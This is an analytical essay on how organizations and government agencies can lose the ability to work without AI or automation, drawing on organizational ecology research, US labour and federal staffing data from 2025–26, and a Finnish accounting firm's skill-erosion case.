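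Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos show formally how an organization can keep getting better at what it does and still decline, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*. In their model, people's tastes drift while the organization's ability to follow them shrinks with age. What it offers suits those tastes less and less, until its revenue no longer covers its fixed costs. This can happen even if its competitors get no stronger. When they fitted a version of the model to American microbreweries and brewpubs, they found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

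Some apparent effects of age come from unmeasured differences between organizations. Suppose 1,000 organizations start in the same year. Half are fragile, with a 20% chance of failing each year, and half are robust, with a 2% chance. These chances never change, so no organization becomes safer as it gets older.

| Year | Fragile organizations at start of year | Robust organizations at start of year | Share failing that year |
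|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 341 | 2.4% |

The failure rate falls by more than three-quarters because the fragile organizations disappear first, but an analyst who couldn't tell the two kinds apart might credit experience. Ruef argues that age effects may shrink or vanish once researchers measure what founders brought with them, how they built up the organization and how far it has fallen behind social change. Unmeasured differences are probably not the whole explanation, though. Singh and Lumsden mention an analysis in which Hannan allowed for them statistically and still found that failure became less likely with age.

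The same illusion could make long-term reliance on AI look safer than it is. If offices that cope badly with an AI system abandon it within three years, the offices still using it after ten will seem to have learned to use it well through practice.

### Employment models in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied how founders choose to employ people. Starting in 1994, its researchers interviewed founders and chief executives of young technology firms in Silicon Valley, and asked the founders whether they had an organizational model in mind when they started their firms. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) used 100 of these firms to examine how founders' models shaped later personnel management.

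Founders differed over what would keep employees at the firm, how to select them and how to control their work. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) draws on answers from both the founder and the current chief executive at 156 firms. Eighty-six founders described one of five common models, and the other 70 described combinations that fitted none of them.

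| Founder's model | What keeps employees | Basis of selection | Means of control | Firms | Chief executive had the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
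| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

Of the 86 firms, 46 still had the founder's model at the time of the interview. The project compared the firms only at founding and at the interview, so it can't show how long the other firms kept the founder's model. A typical firm was about six years old when the researchers first visited.

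In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that firms that had changed their model lost more employees. Annual turnover averaged 13%. Their simplest equation implies turnover of about 7% at a firm that kept its founder's model and about 21% at a firm that changed it on all three dimensions. The article mistakenly gives a difference of only 3.9 percentage points because it squares the change in the square root of turnover instead of squaring each prediction and then subtracting. Turnover was especially high at firms that moved from the star model to bureaucracy, while moves from engineering to bureaucracy seemed less disruptive.

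The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, whom Baron and colleagues describe as a disenchanted old guard. This suggests that an institution can lose its capacity to work without AI even if its staff forget nothing. A licensing office that starts hiring people to check drafts, and judges them by how many they clear, has changed both its basis of selection and its means of control. If experienced caseworkers dislike the new job and leave, the office loses the people who can still decide a case alone.

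Changing the employment model was also associated with a higher risk of failure, at roughly triple the hazard rate. The sample had 154 firms, and only 28 failed after the researchers had sampled them, so the estimate is rough and the data are compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 9 times the risk. Bringing in a chief executive from outside had no appreciable effect unless the model changed too. Hannan and colleagues also report that none of the 11 firms founded on the commitment model failed, but even at the average risk, the chance of all 11 surviving would have been about one in nine.

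A more serious doubt concerns why firms changed their models. In the turnover study, a firm that was already losing staff might have changed its model to stop the losses. The failure study is stronger here because the researchers recorded the models before any firms failed, but financial trouble could still have caused both the change and the failure. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs. The researchers found no predictors of change beyond industry, revenue and age, which they had taken into account, though they concede that this doesn't settle the matter. The same problem would arise in studying an institution that adopts AI during a budget crisis.

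### The cohort test

These findings suggest a test of whether founding an institution around AI weakens it. An evaluator would compare institutions founded before and after AI became routine, measuring both groups at the same age with the AI switched off. If the later cohort did worse at five years old and by a similar margin at fifteen, that would be evidence of imprinting. If the gap closed, the later cohort probably just needed longer to build its skills.

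Matching on age removes the liability of newness from the comparison, but institutions founded in different years must then be measured in different years. An office founded in 2015 was five years old in 2020, and one founded in 2025 will be five in 2030, under different budgets, laws and labour markets. Researchers distinguish between age effects, due to how long an institution has existed; period effects, due to the calendar year and felt by every institution at once; and cohort effects, due to when the institution began.

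No quantity of data can fully separate the three, because any two of them fix the third. Let A be an institution's age, C its founding year and P the current year, so that P = C + A. Suppose each has a straight-line effect on unaided capacity:

capacity = aA + pP + cC

For any number k, replacing a with a + k, p with p − k, and c with c + k leaves the predictions unchanged, because the added terms come to k(A + C − P), which is always zero. For example, if unaided capacity falls by 2 points each calendar year in every institution, it is equally accurate to say that institutions lose 2 points for each year of age and start 2 points lower for each later year of founding. The decline is a period effect in the first description and an effect of ageing and founding conditions in the second, but both fit every possible observation equally well.

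Some combinations of these effects can still be estimated. Comparing two cohorts at the same age gives c + p, the cohort effect plus the period effect, for each year between their foundings. Comparing them in the same year gives c − a, the cohort effect minus the age effect. Sudden breaks are also easier to interpret than steady trends. If unaided capacity dropped sharply among offices founded after 2024 but did not change in older offices over the same years, a smooth trend in age or period could not explain the drop. However, AI has become routine gradually, so a clean break is unlikely.

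A better approach is to find places that adopted AI at different times. If one region allowed AI drafting in 2025 and its neighbour waited until 2030, the evaluator could compare offices in the two regions that were founded in the same year and measured on the same date, and so are the same age. The regions might differ in other ways, but an evaluator can investigate those differences, unlike the arithmetic problem above.

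It is too early to run the test on firms founded around generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a firm started in response to it is about four years old at most, an age at which many new organizations fail for ordinary reasons. The largest recent payroll study doesn't help much, because its main sample includes only firms with records in every month since January 2021, which excludes any founded after ChatGPT appeared. Governments rarely create enough courts or tax agencies in one period to make up a founding cohort, but nearly all public institutions hire, so they have cohorts of staff.

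### Early-career hiring in jobs exposed to AI

Staff who learned their jobs before AI can become a minority within six years. Baron and colleagues calculate that if 13% of employees leave each year, 43% of the original group remain after six years, and if 26% leave each year, 16% remain. Once they are a minority, an institution's capacity to work without AI depends mostly on who has joined since and what they have learned.

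The most detailed evidence on who is joining covers the whole American labour market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups. The study first came out in August 2025, and the latest version follows employment to June 2026.

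Overall employment has held up, even in exposed occupations, except among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This makes a period effect a less likely explanation, because a general downturn in those occupations should have hurt experienced workers too.

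Employers mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them, and separation rates fell. The people affected therefore never appear in an organization's records, and nobody has to be dismissed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues base this distinction on a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which is a rough guide to how employers use AI.

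Whether AI caused the decline is in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and a hiring freeze hurts people looking for their first job more than people already employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this and other explanations by adjusting for the characteristics of each occupation. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

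| Adjustment | Relative change in employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is a much better rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the result is statistically compatible with both no effect and an effect of 19 points. The education adjustment is hard to interpret. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, it correctly removes their difficulties from the estimate. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, it removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

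There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were following different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their earlier relative position. The decline is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

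The best-known evidence on the other side is Danish. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, precisely enough to rule out average effects larger than about 2%. This is strong evidence against large early losses among people who already had jobs. It conflicts only partly with the American findings, which also show little change in base pay and trace the decline to reduced hiring. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, so both sets of results could be correct.

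The cause of a fall in hiring matters less for early warning than the dispute suggests. An agency that halves its intake of trainees will be short of experts later, whether it did so because of interest rates or AI. But the cause affects whether hiring is likely to recover by itself, and therefore what the agency should do. Agencies can check their own risk by counting their recruits, because national figures can't show which agencies are at risk.

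### Intake falls years before the number of experts

Suppose a profession has 90 experts. Each year three retire and three newly trained people replace them. Training takes five years, so there are always 15 trainees. Then the profession halves its intake to three recruits every two years, perhaps because AI now does the work trainees used to do.

| Years since the cut | Recruits per year | Trainees | Experts | Experts and trainees |
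|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 90 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 82.5 |

The number of experts doesn't change for five years, because people who began training before the cut are still qualifying. It then falls by 1.5 a year and reaches 75 by year fifteen. A manager who watched intake would see a 50% drop immediately. One who watched total headcount would see a 1.4% decline in the first year, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. One who counted only experts would see no change until after year five.

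In general, the lead time and the delay before a remedy works both equal the length of training. If the profession restores its intake in year five, just before the number of experts starts to fall, the new recruits don't qualify until year ten, by which time the number has fallen to 82.5. If it waits until it has lost 5% of its experts, it acts in year eight and the number stops falling at 78 in year thirteen. In both cases the restored intake only holds the number steady, and increasing the number again would take more than three recruits a year.

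The example assumes that three experts retire each year, however many are left. If one in thirty retires each year instead, the profession has 77 experts in year fifteen and eventually settles at 45, half the original number. The lead time is still five years. It would be shorter if experts began leaving early, as the old guard did in Silicon Valley. An employer could hide its shortage for a while by hiring experts from elsewhere, but not every employer can do this at once.

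Lower intake does not always signal a decline in expertise. A profession may need fewer experts because some of its skills are obsolete or because each expert can now do more. Steady intake can also hide a decline, and this is harder to spot. An office could keep hiring three people a year, put them through five years of approving AI drafts and record them as qualified. If only half of them learned to decide a case alone, the office's unaided capacity would follow the same path from 90 to 75 while intake and headcount stayed constant. Counting recruits is therefore useful only if the office also checks how many of them have learned to do the work themselves.

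## Government agencies: survival without capacity

The history of American federal agencies gives little reason to think agencies that have lost the ability to do their jobs close more often than sound ones. Closures are therefore probably a poor measure of erosion in government, although organizational ecologists have built most of their work on them. They are easier to study than training records because they are public and dated, while an institution's training records are usually private.

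### How often agencies close

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies rarely disappear. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman tested this by comparing the US agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) summarizes his result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6%. This understates the risk, because many of the 421 began after 1923 and were on the list only because they had lasted until 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives a fairer estimate that 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which is still only about 0.3% a year.

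Lewis found a much higher rate. He used the *United States Government Manual* to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article misprints it as 62%. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

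Part of the gap exists because Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Works Progress Administration, which ran from 1935 to 1942. There were many of these. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that about half closed within 12 years and only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be unusually durable.

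The rest depends largely on what counts as a death. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency that had changed its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. In 1949, for example, the National Archives moved into the General Services Administration, with a new name and new duties over federal records. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues treat it as the old one because the same man ran it from the same building with the same staff.

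The death rate of government agencies depends on what counts as a death. If, over twenty years, a government abolishes one of its ten agencies, merges two into larger departments, and gives three more new names, locations and duties, the rate is 10% counting only abolition, 30% counting mergers as well, and 60% counting the restructured agencies too. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) found that definitions varied so much that they could not combine the results of different studies. Two of the studies they reviewed put terminations at 58% and 71% over 23 years, and they suspect that the second used a definition biased toward finding deaths. They would drop the language of life and death and study each kind of transition separately.

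That would be an improvement, but it would not help much to measure erosion, since none of these definitions refers to how well an agency does its job.

### What closures respond to

The evidence suggests that agencies close mostly for political reasons, so closures would be a poor measure of performance even without the arguments over definition. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate, its risk of being closed at a given time, was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at its creation. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Congress closed its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, after Republicans who resented the office's move into areas such as health care won a majority. Agencies do also close after conspicuous failures, as the federal regulator of savings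 and loans did in 1989. But politicians disagree about what counts as a failure, and an agency's opponents are quicker to conclude that it has failed.

An agency's survival also depends on its age. The political economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis tested this in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), using a revised version of Lewis's data that excluded temporary bodies. Of 398 agencies, 227 (57%) had ended by 1997. The hazard rate started low, peaked at about year five and then declined unevenly, so Downs was wrong about the early years.

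One of the models they fitted allows the hazard rate either to fall from the start or to rise and then fall. If t is an agency's age and m is the median lifetime, the hazard rate is

h(t) = (k/m)(t/m)^(k−1) / (1 + (t/m)^k)

The rate peaks at age m(k − 1)^(1/k), where m is the median lifetime, if k is above 1, and otherwise only falls. Carpenter and Lewis's estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.35, which puts the peak at 46% of the median lifetime, or about five and a half years if the median is 12 years.

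Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency slowly. Agencies rarely make the news, and when they do it is usually because something has gone wrong. Closing one is costly and practically irreversible, so politicians wait until they have learned enough about it. If this is right, closures are unlikely to expose dependence on AI, because an agency whose staff are losing their skills while its AI keeps the work getting done produces few of the public failures from which politicians learn.

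Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government was short of money. In their estimates, a deficit $100 billion larger (in 1995 dollars) was associated with a hazard rate of closure about a third lower. They attribute this to the short-term costs of closing an agency, which include severance pay and concessions to its supporters. A government short of money can still cut an agency's budget. Periods of large deficits might therefore produce many weakened agencies and few closures, and the failure rate would fall while agencies were losing capacity.

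Carpenter and Lewis consider agencies that budget cuts have left "effectively dead", and suggest the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as examples. They exclude such cases from their analysis, partly because they think them rare and partly because formal closure often follows. That is reasonable in a study of termination, but it removes the cases of most interest for studying erosion. Their observation that closure often follows also suggests that deep budget cuts could be a leading indicator of closure, though they give no figures on how often or how soon it does.

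Organizational ecology's other main idea, structural inertia, has had one good test on public bodies. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 (52%) ended. It counted changes in each agency's mission statement and compared the timing of those changes with new legislation. Agencies that changed their mission before Congress required it were more likely to end, as inertia theory predicts, but agencies that stayed the same did not survive significantly longer. Changing when the law did seems to have been safest. Few agencies would rewrite their mission statement when they bought an AI drafting system, so a study of this design would probably miss the adoption of AI.

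### Permanently failing organizations

An organization can survive for a long time while doing its work badly. In *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker distinguish an organization's performance from its persistence and reject the view that efficient organizations constantly replace inefficient ones. Many people depend on an organization's existence more than on its results. Employees want their salaries, suppliers want their contracts, and local residents want the jobs. If these people can prevent closure but lack the influence or interest to bring about improvement, the organization survives and keeps failing.

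The imaginary licensing office would be well protected in this way, whether or not its decisions were any good. Childminders can't work legally without a licence and can't get one elsewhere, so even those it treats badly need it to stay open. Its caseworkers and software vendor want it open too. Politicians would have to find another body to issue licences before they could close it.

AI would make it easier for such a body to persist. Delays used to reveal that an office was failing, and they annoyed the people who wanted it to exist. If AI keeps licences arriving on time, those people have little reason to complain.

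Closure can also mislead, because an agency's capacity may survive it. In 1995 Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, so much of its capacity presumably survived. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed the same year, but budget cuts had arguably disabled it years earlier. A failure rate counts the two closures alike and records the commission's failure much too late. Closures can show how governments rearrange their agencies, but they give almost no warning that an agency is losing its capacity.

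### The US federal government in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has recently lost staff while expanding its use of AI, so the order of events matters. The cuts began in February 2025 under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative Elon Musk led for its first four months. According to Government Executive's *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption*, 348,219 people left federal employment in 2025 and 116,912 joined. The article puts the net loss at nearly 238,000, although the difference between those two figures is only about 231,000. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) puts the reduction at about 250,000.

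Hiring fell by 55.6%, from an estimated 263,000 people the year before. The departures removed experienced staff immediately, and the fall in hiring will cause a second shortage later, when the missing recruits would have finished learning their jobs.

The amount of expertise that left with these people is harder to determine. The Office of Personnel Management cancelled its annual survey of federal employees for 2025, so the government has no results from that year to compare with earlier ones. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran a similar survey of 11,083 employees and found steep declines in morale. Its chief executive, Max Stier, said that the lost expertise would take decades to repair, and named food safety inspection and Social Security processing among the services at risk. He may well be right, but a survey of morale does not measure what an agency can still do.

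AI use is better documented, because federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares these inventories over three years. The table's totals for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the growth rates it reports.

| Year | AI uses listed | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 720, at 21 agencies | In October, the president orders a hiring surge for AI specialists |
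| 2024 | About 2,130 | Agencies advertise 318 technical jobs that call for AI skills |
| 2025 | More than 3,600, at 41 agencies | A hiring freeze and, from February, mass departures |

The inventories grew by about 1,400 entries in the year before the cuts and about 1,500 in the year after, so they give no sign that losing staff made agencies adopt AI faster. But the evidence is rough because agencies report their own uses, the reporting instructions changed in both 2024 and 2025, and the lists leave out any AI that DOGE itself used.

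Of the AI uses whose status is known, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Systems that aren't yet in service can't have caused staff to forget their work, and most of the others were probably too new to have done so on any scale. Staff departures account for most of whatever capacity the government lost in 2025. If an agency then brings in AI to cover for the people who left, its dependence on AI begins as a result of lost capacity, though it may later cause further losses.

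AI use could later become a cause of lost capacity. An agency that uses AI to keep up with its work after a staff cut has less reason to replace the people who left, and new recruits may learn to approve drafts instead of deciding cases. The original loss, which rehiring might have reversed, would then be much harder to undo.

The dates are also consistent with AI having contributed to the loss without replacing anybody. The administration openly linked AI to reducing the workforce, so a belief that AI would soon do the work may have encouraged cuts before any system was ready. An evaluator would need to record the reasons managers gave for each cut as well as its date.

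The cuts also removed some of the people who could have made AI work. About a quarter of the AI job listings that Brookings counted since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, which meant that many of the people hired were still on probation and easy to dismiss. DOGE also eliminated 18F, a small agency that built digital services for the rest of government. The administration later began recruiting technologists for two-year terms, but between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. Government Executive cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found agencies also organize work in ways poorly suited to AI.

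A shortage of technical staff affects an agency's self-governance as well as its output. Among systems whose developers are listed in the inventories, contractors helped develop 72% of those in full use but only about half of those not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not finished products. Either way, an agency needs people who understand a contractor's system well enough to question it. More than 85% of the deployed systems that agencies class as "high-impact" lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may still be checking these systems, but the missing information makes that impossible to confirm.

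### The case that AI adds capacity

An understaffed agency may be better off with AI than without it. A British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, described in a commentary in Social Europe, found that an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day, or just under 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If staff spent all the saved time on useful work of the same quality, the assistant could make up for losing about 6% of an office's staff. It would not make up for losing 30%, though systems that draft whole decisions might.

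Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, give the most developed version of this case. Their model divides an agency into routine staff (N_L) and experts (N_H), and adds a quantity of AI (A). AI replaces routine work, which follows rules, and assists expert work, which requires judgement. The agency's director wants a large organization that performs well:

U_D = B(N_L + N_H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

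B is the value to the director of running a bigger agency, and θ is how far AI counts toward its size. Q is output, α is the weight the director gives it, C is cost, and P is the political trouble that AI brings. A politician who oversees the agency has a different set of aims:

U_P = βQ − γC − R(A) − L(ΔN)

Here β and γ are the weights on output and cost, R is organized resistance to automation, and L is the political penalty for any visible increase or decrease in staff numbers. Because pay scales are rigid and civil servants are hard to dismiss, the agency adjusts mainly by changing its mix of jobs. It ends up with fewer routine posts and more expert ones, and therefore more expertise.

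Pieroni and Rossello Roig compare this prediction with federal staffing records from early 2019 to late 2024. They give each occupation a fixed score for how much of its work AI could affect, and average the scores across each agency's staff. When an agency's average rose by 0.10, its share of routine staff fell by about 2 percentage points and its share of experts rose by about 2 points.

This is much weaker support for the model than it first appears. Because the scores never change, an agency's average can rise only if its mix of occupations changes. Suppose an agency has 50 routine workers in jobs that score 0.4 and 50 experts in jobs that score 0.9, for an average of 0.65. If it replaces ten of the routine workers with experts, the average rises to 0.70, even if nobody at the agency has ever used AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig say that they measure exposure, not use. They also report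 that the pattern holds after they adjust for the average exposure of routine jobs. But it reverses when they define experts as the best-paid quarter of staff, which they attribute to highly paid managers whose work AI assists less.

The events of 2025 cast doubt on the model's assumptions that employment protections prevent rapid cuts and that visible cuts hurt politicians. The administration treated visible cuts as an achievement, so L may have had the wrong sign for staff reductions. The model also lets the director choose how many experts to employ but leaves out where they come from. If experts learn their judgement in routine posts, as the Social Europe commentary argues, an agency that automates those posts will eventually run short of experts too.

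AI may still help understaffed agencies. The good outcome described in the model is plausible, and an agency that kept its experts and continued to train new ones might well reach it.

### Figures that would separate the two accounts

Suppose the licensing office loses 12 of its 40 caseworkers to a budget cut and then buys the AI system. Three years later, the office might be in either of two conditions.

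| | Before the cut | After the cut, before the AI | Three years on, AI adds capacity | Three years on, AI deepens the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 40 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Able to decide a case alone | 40 | 28 | 28 | 16 |
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 7,000 | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Decisions a year with the AI off | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| AI dependence | 0% | 0% | 44% | 68% |

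Headcount and output are identical in the last two columns, and dependence rises in both. The columns differ in unaided capacity, which stays the same after the AI arrives in one case and falls by 3,000 decisions in the other. An evaluator who had only the first and last columns would blame the AI for a loss of 6,000 decisions, when the budget cut caused half of it.

Social Europe's commentary proposes a "dependency index" that tracks the gap between what staff can do with the system and without it. The index would be more informative than output alone, but the gap can widen without any loss of skill. It would therefore be better to report separately how staff perform without the system, starting before it goes into service.

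Two figures that are easier to collect would help where an agency can't switch its AI off. The first is the share of recruits hired since the AI arrived who have qualified to decide cases alone. It should stay steady if AI is adding capacity and fall if AI is replacing training. The second is the share of expert posts the agency refills after people leave. If the agency refills them, the optimistic account becomes more credible. If it leaves them empty because output hasn't fallen, the AI is replacing expertise that the agency will later need to supervise it.

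The federal inventories can't yet provide any of this. They list systems without recording how many qualified staff the office using each system had before or after adopting it. Many entries also lack a permanent identifier, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. For most systems on the 2025 list, a researcher could not reliably tell whether they arrived before or after the staff left.

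## An accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing

The order of events is much clearer at an accounting firm in Northern Europe. In 2008 the firm adopted software that handled a difficult part of its clients' tax reporting. When it withdrew the software in 2015, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which calls the firm AccComp and uses pseudonyms for its staff.

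The software was rule-based automation, which Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes as a "non-AI" system. The case is still useful because organizations rarely remove a system after years of reliance and then let researchers study the effects.

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the software vendor and one at a national association of accounting firms. Every interview took place after the withdrawal, so the evidence about the years with the software is mostly people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants' skills. The two accounts differ on how long AccComp used the software. The earlier one gives over a decade, and the later one, which draws on more interviews, gives seven years.

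### Seven years with the software

The software managed fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and vehicles. A company spreads the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. In Finland, where the firm is based, the depreciation a company records in its books can differ from the amount it claims for tax, and somebody has to track the difference. For example, a company might record €20,000 of depreciation on a machine each year but claim only €15,000 for tax. If nobody allocates the remaining €5,000 correctly, the error reaches €25,000 after five years and is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

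With the software, the accountants only had to enter an asset's price and depreciation method. It calculated both sets of figures, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed, and users could press a key to see how it had reached a figure.

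AccComp knew that its staff needed to keep their expertise. It appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. But the others didn't have to attend outside courses, and nobody assessed what they knew. Amy, who joined at about the time the software arrived, often stopped listening during internal training because she expected the software to take care of any new rules. Her colleague Mary copied the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office without much thought. They rarely used the software's explanation key.

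### Withdrawal and recovery

AccComp's managers removed the software because they wanted one standard accounting system across the company. They did not know how much of the fixed-asset work it did, and its replacement had no functions for that work. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

The accountants had asked for automatic features in the new system but could not say exactly which ones they needed. One of them later recalled that the company had turned down a "luxury feature" that proved to be the allocation of depreciation differences. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because the accountants had not known they had to. AccComp hired consultants from the old software's vendor, who reconstructed the figures and corrected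 the tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures, and an accountant said AccComp would have faced sanctions if it had not fixed them.

The accountants had lost skill at tasks they knew about, such as calculating depreciation in a spreadsheet, and this was obvious as soon as they tried. They had also lost awareness that another step existed, so they left it out, and nobody noticed for months. Switching the software off for a day would probably have exposed the first problem but not the second.

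To recover, the accountants studied the law and the software's manual, and worked out its methods from old client records they could still open. They solved example cases together and wrote their own manuals. AccComp sent them to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, but expected each team to keep the knowledge needed to do that work.

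Some employees had never learned the skills that others had lost. Sue, who had been at AccComp for 15 years, had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that Amy had not managed fixed assets before the software arrived and never acquired the manual skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review of AI in medicine, calls the first problem deskilling and the second "never-skilling". Retesting experienced staff every year could detect deskilling, but an employer would have to test newer staff to detect never-skilling.

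### The vicious circle

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a model of four feedback loops. In the model, "attention" has three parts: being aware of what the task involves, maintaining one's own competence, and checking the output.

| Loop | Chain of effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Burdensome task → more attention → more skill → lighter burden | Corrects itself slowly |
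| Reliance | Burdensome task → more reliance on software → lighter burden | Corrects itself immediately |
| Erosion among workers | More reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → heavier burden → more reliance | Feeds itself |
| Erosion in the organization | More reliance → better performance → complacent managers → less effort to maintain skills → less attention → less skill → heavier burden → more reliance | Feeds itself |

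Practice and reliance on software both make the work easier, but practice takes years and software helps at once, so people tend to rely on the software. This reliance sets off the two erosion loops. The task becomes harder to do by hand, but nobody notices while the software is running. Managers see good results and have no business reason to insist on training.

The model fits what the accountants described, but the researchers built it from those same interviews, so the case can't test it. It has no equations or rates, so it can't predict how quickly skill disappears. "Complacency" may also be the wrong word for some of the behaviour. Amy said that people were too busy to look into things unless they had to. For seven years the software almost never made a mistake, so an accountant who spent an afternoon checking its reports would usually have found nothing. If it made sense for each accountant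 to neglect the skill, telling staff to be more careful would probably achieve little, and the employer would have to set aside time for practice.

### What someone could have noticed

Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for "warning signs" in the three parts of attention. Judging by the interviews, a manager or auditor could have checked several things before 2015.

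| Possible check | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|
| Can accountants explain an entry? | Asked where a tax figure came from, an accountant replied that it came from the software's report |
| How often do they open the software's explanations? | Rarely |
| How often do they question its output? | They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them |
| Who has to keep up with the rules? | Only the key user |
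| How many people could do the work alone? | Few, and the firm depended heavily on the key user |

These checks would have taken little effort. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the work well, got the answer in the first row just by asking. One of the researchers, interviewed by Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, suggested regular audits in which employees are asked to justify an output.

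The firm's ordinary records would not have shown the lost skill. The software made fewer errors than people had, so the tax office asked fewer questions. A staff survey would have missed the loss too, since Amy said she had had no worries and her team leader, John, said the firm had not recognized that skills could erode. The accountants could not have reported that they no longer knew how to allocate depreciation differences, because they didn't know that anyone had to do this. An outside expert might have found the gap by listing every step the law requires and asking who did each one.

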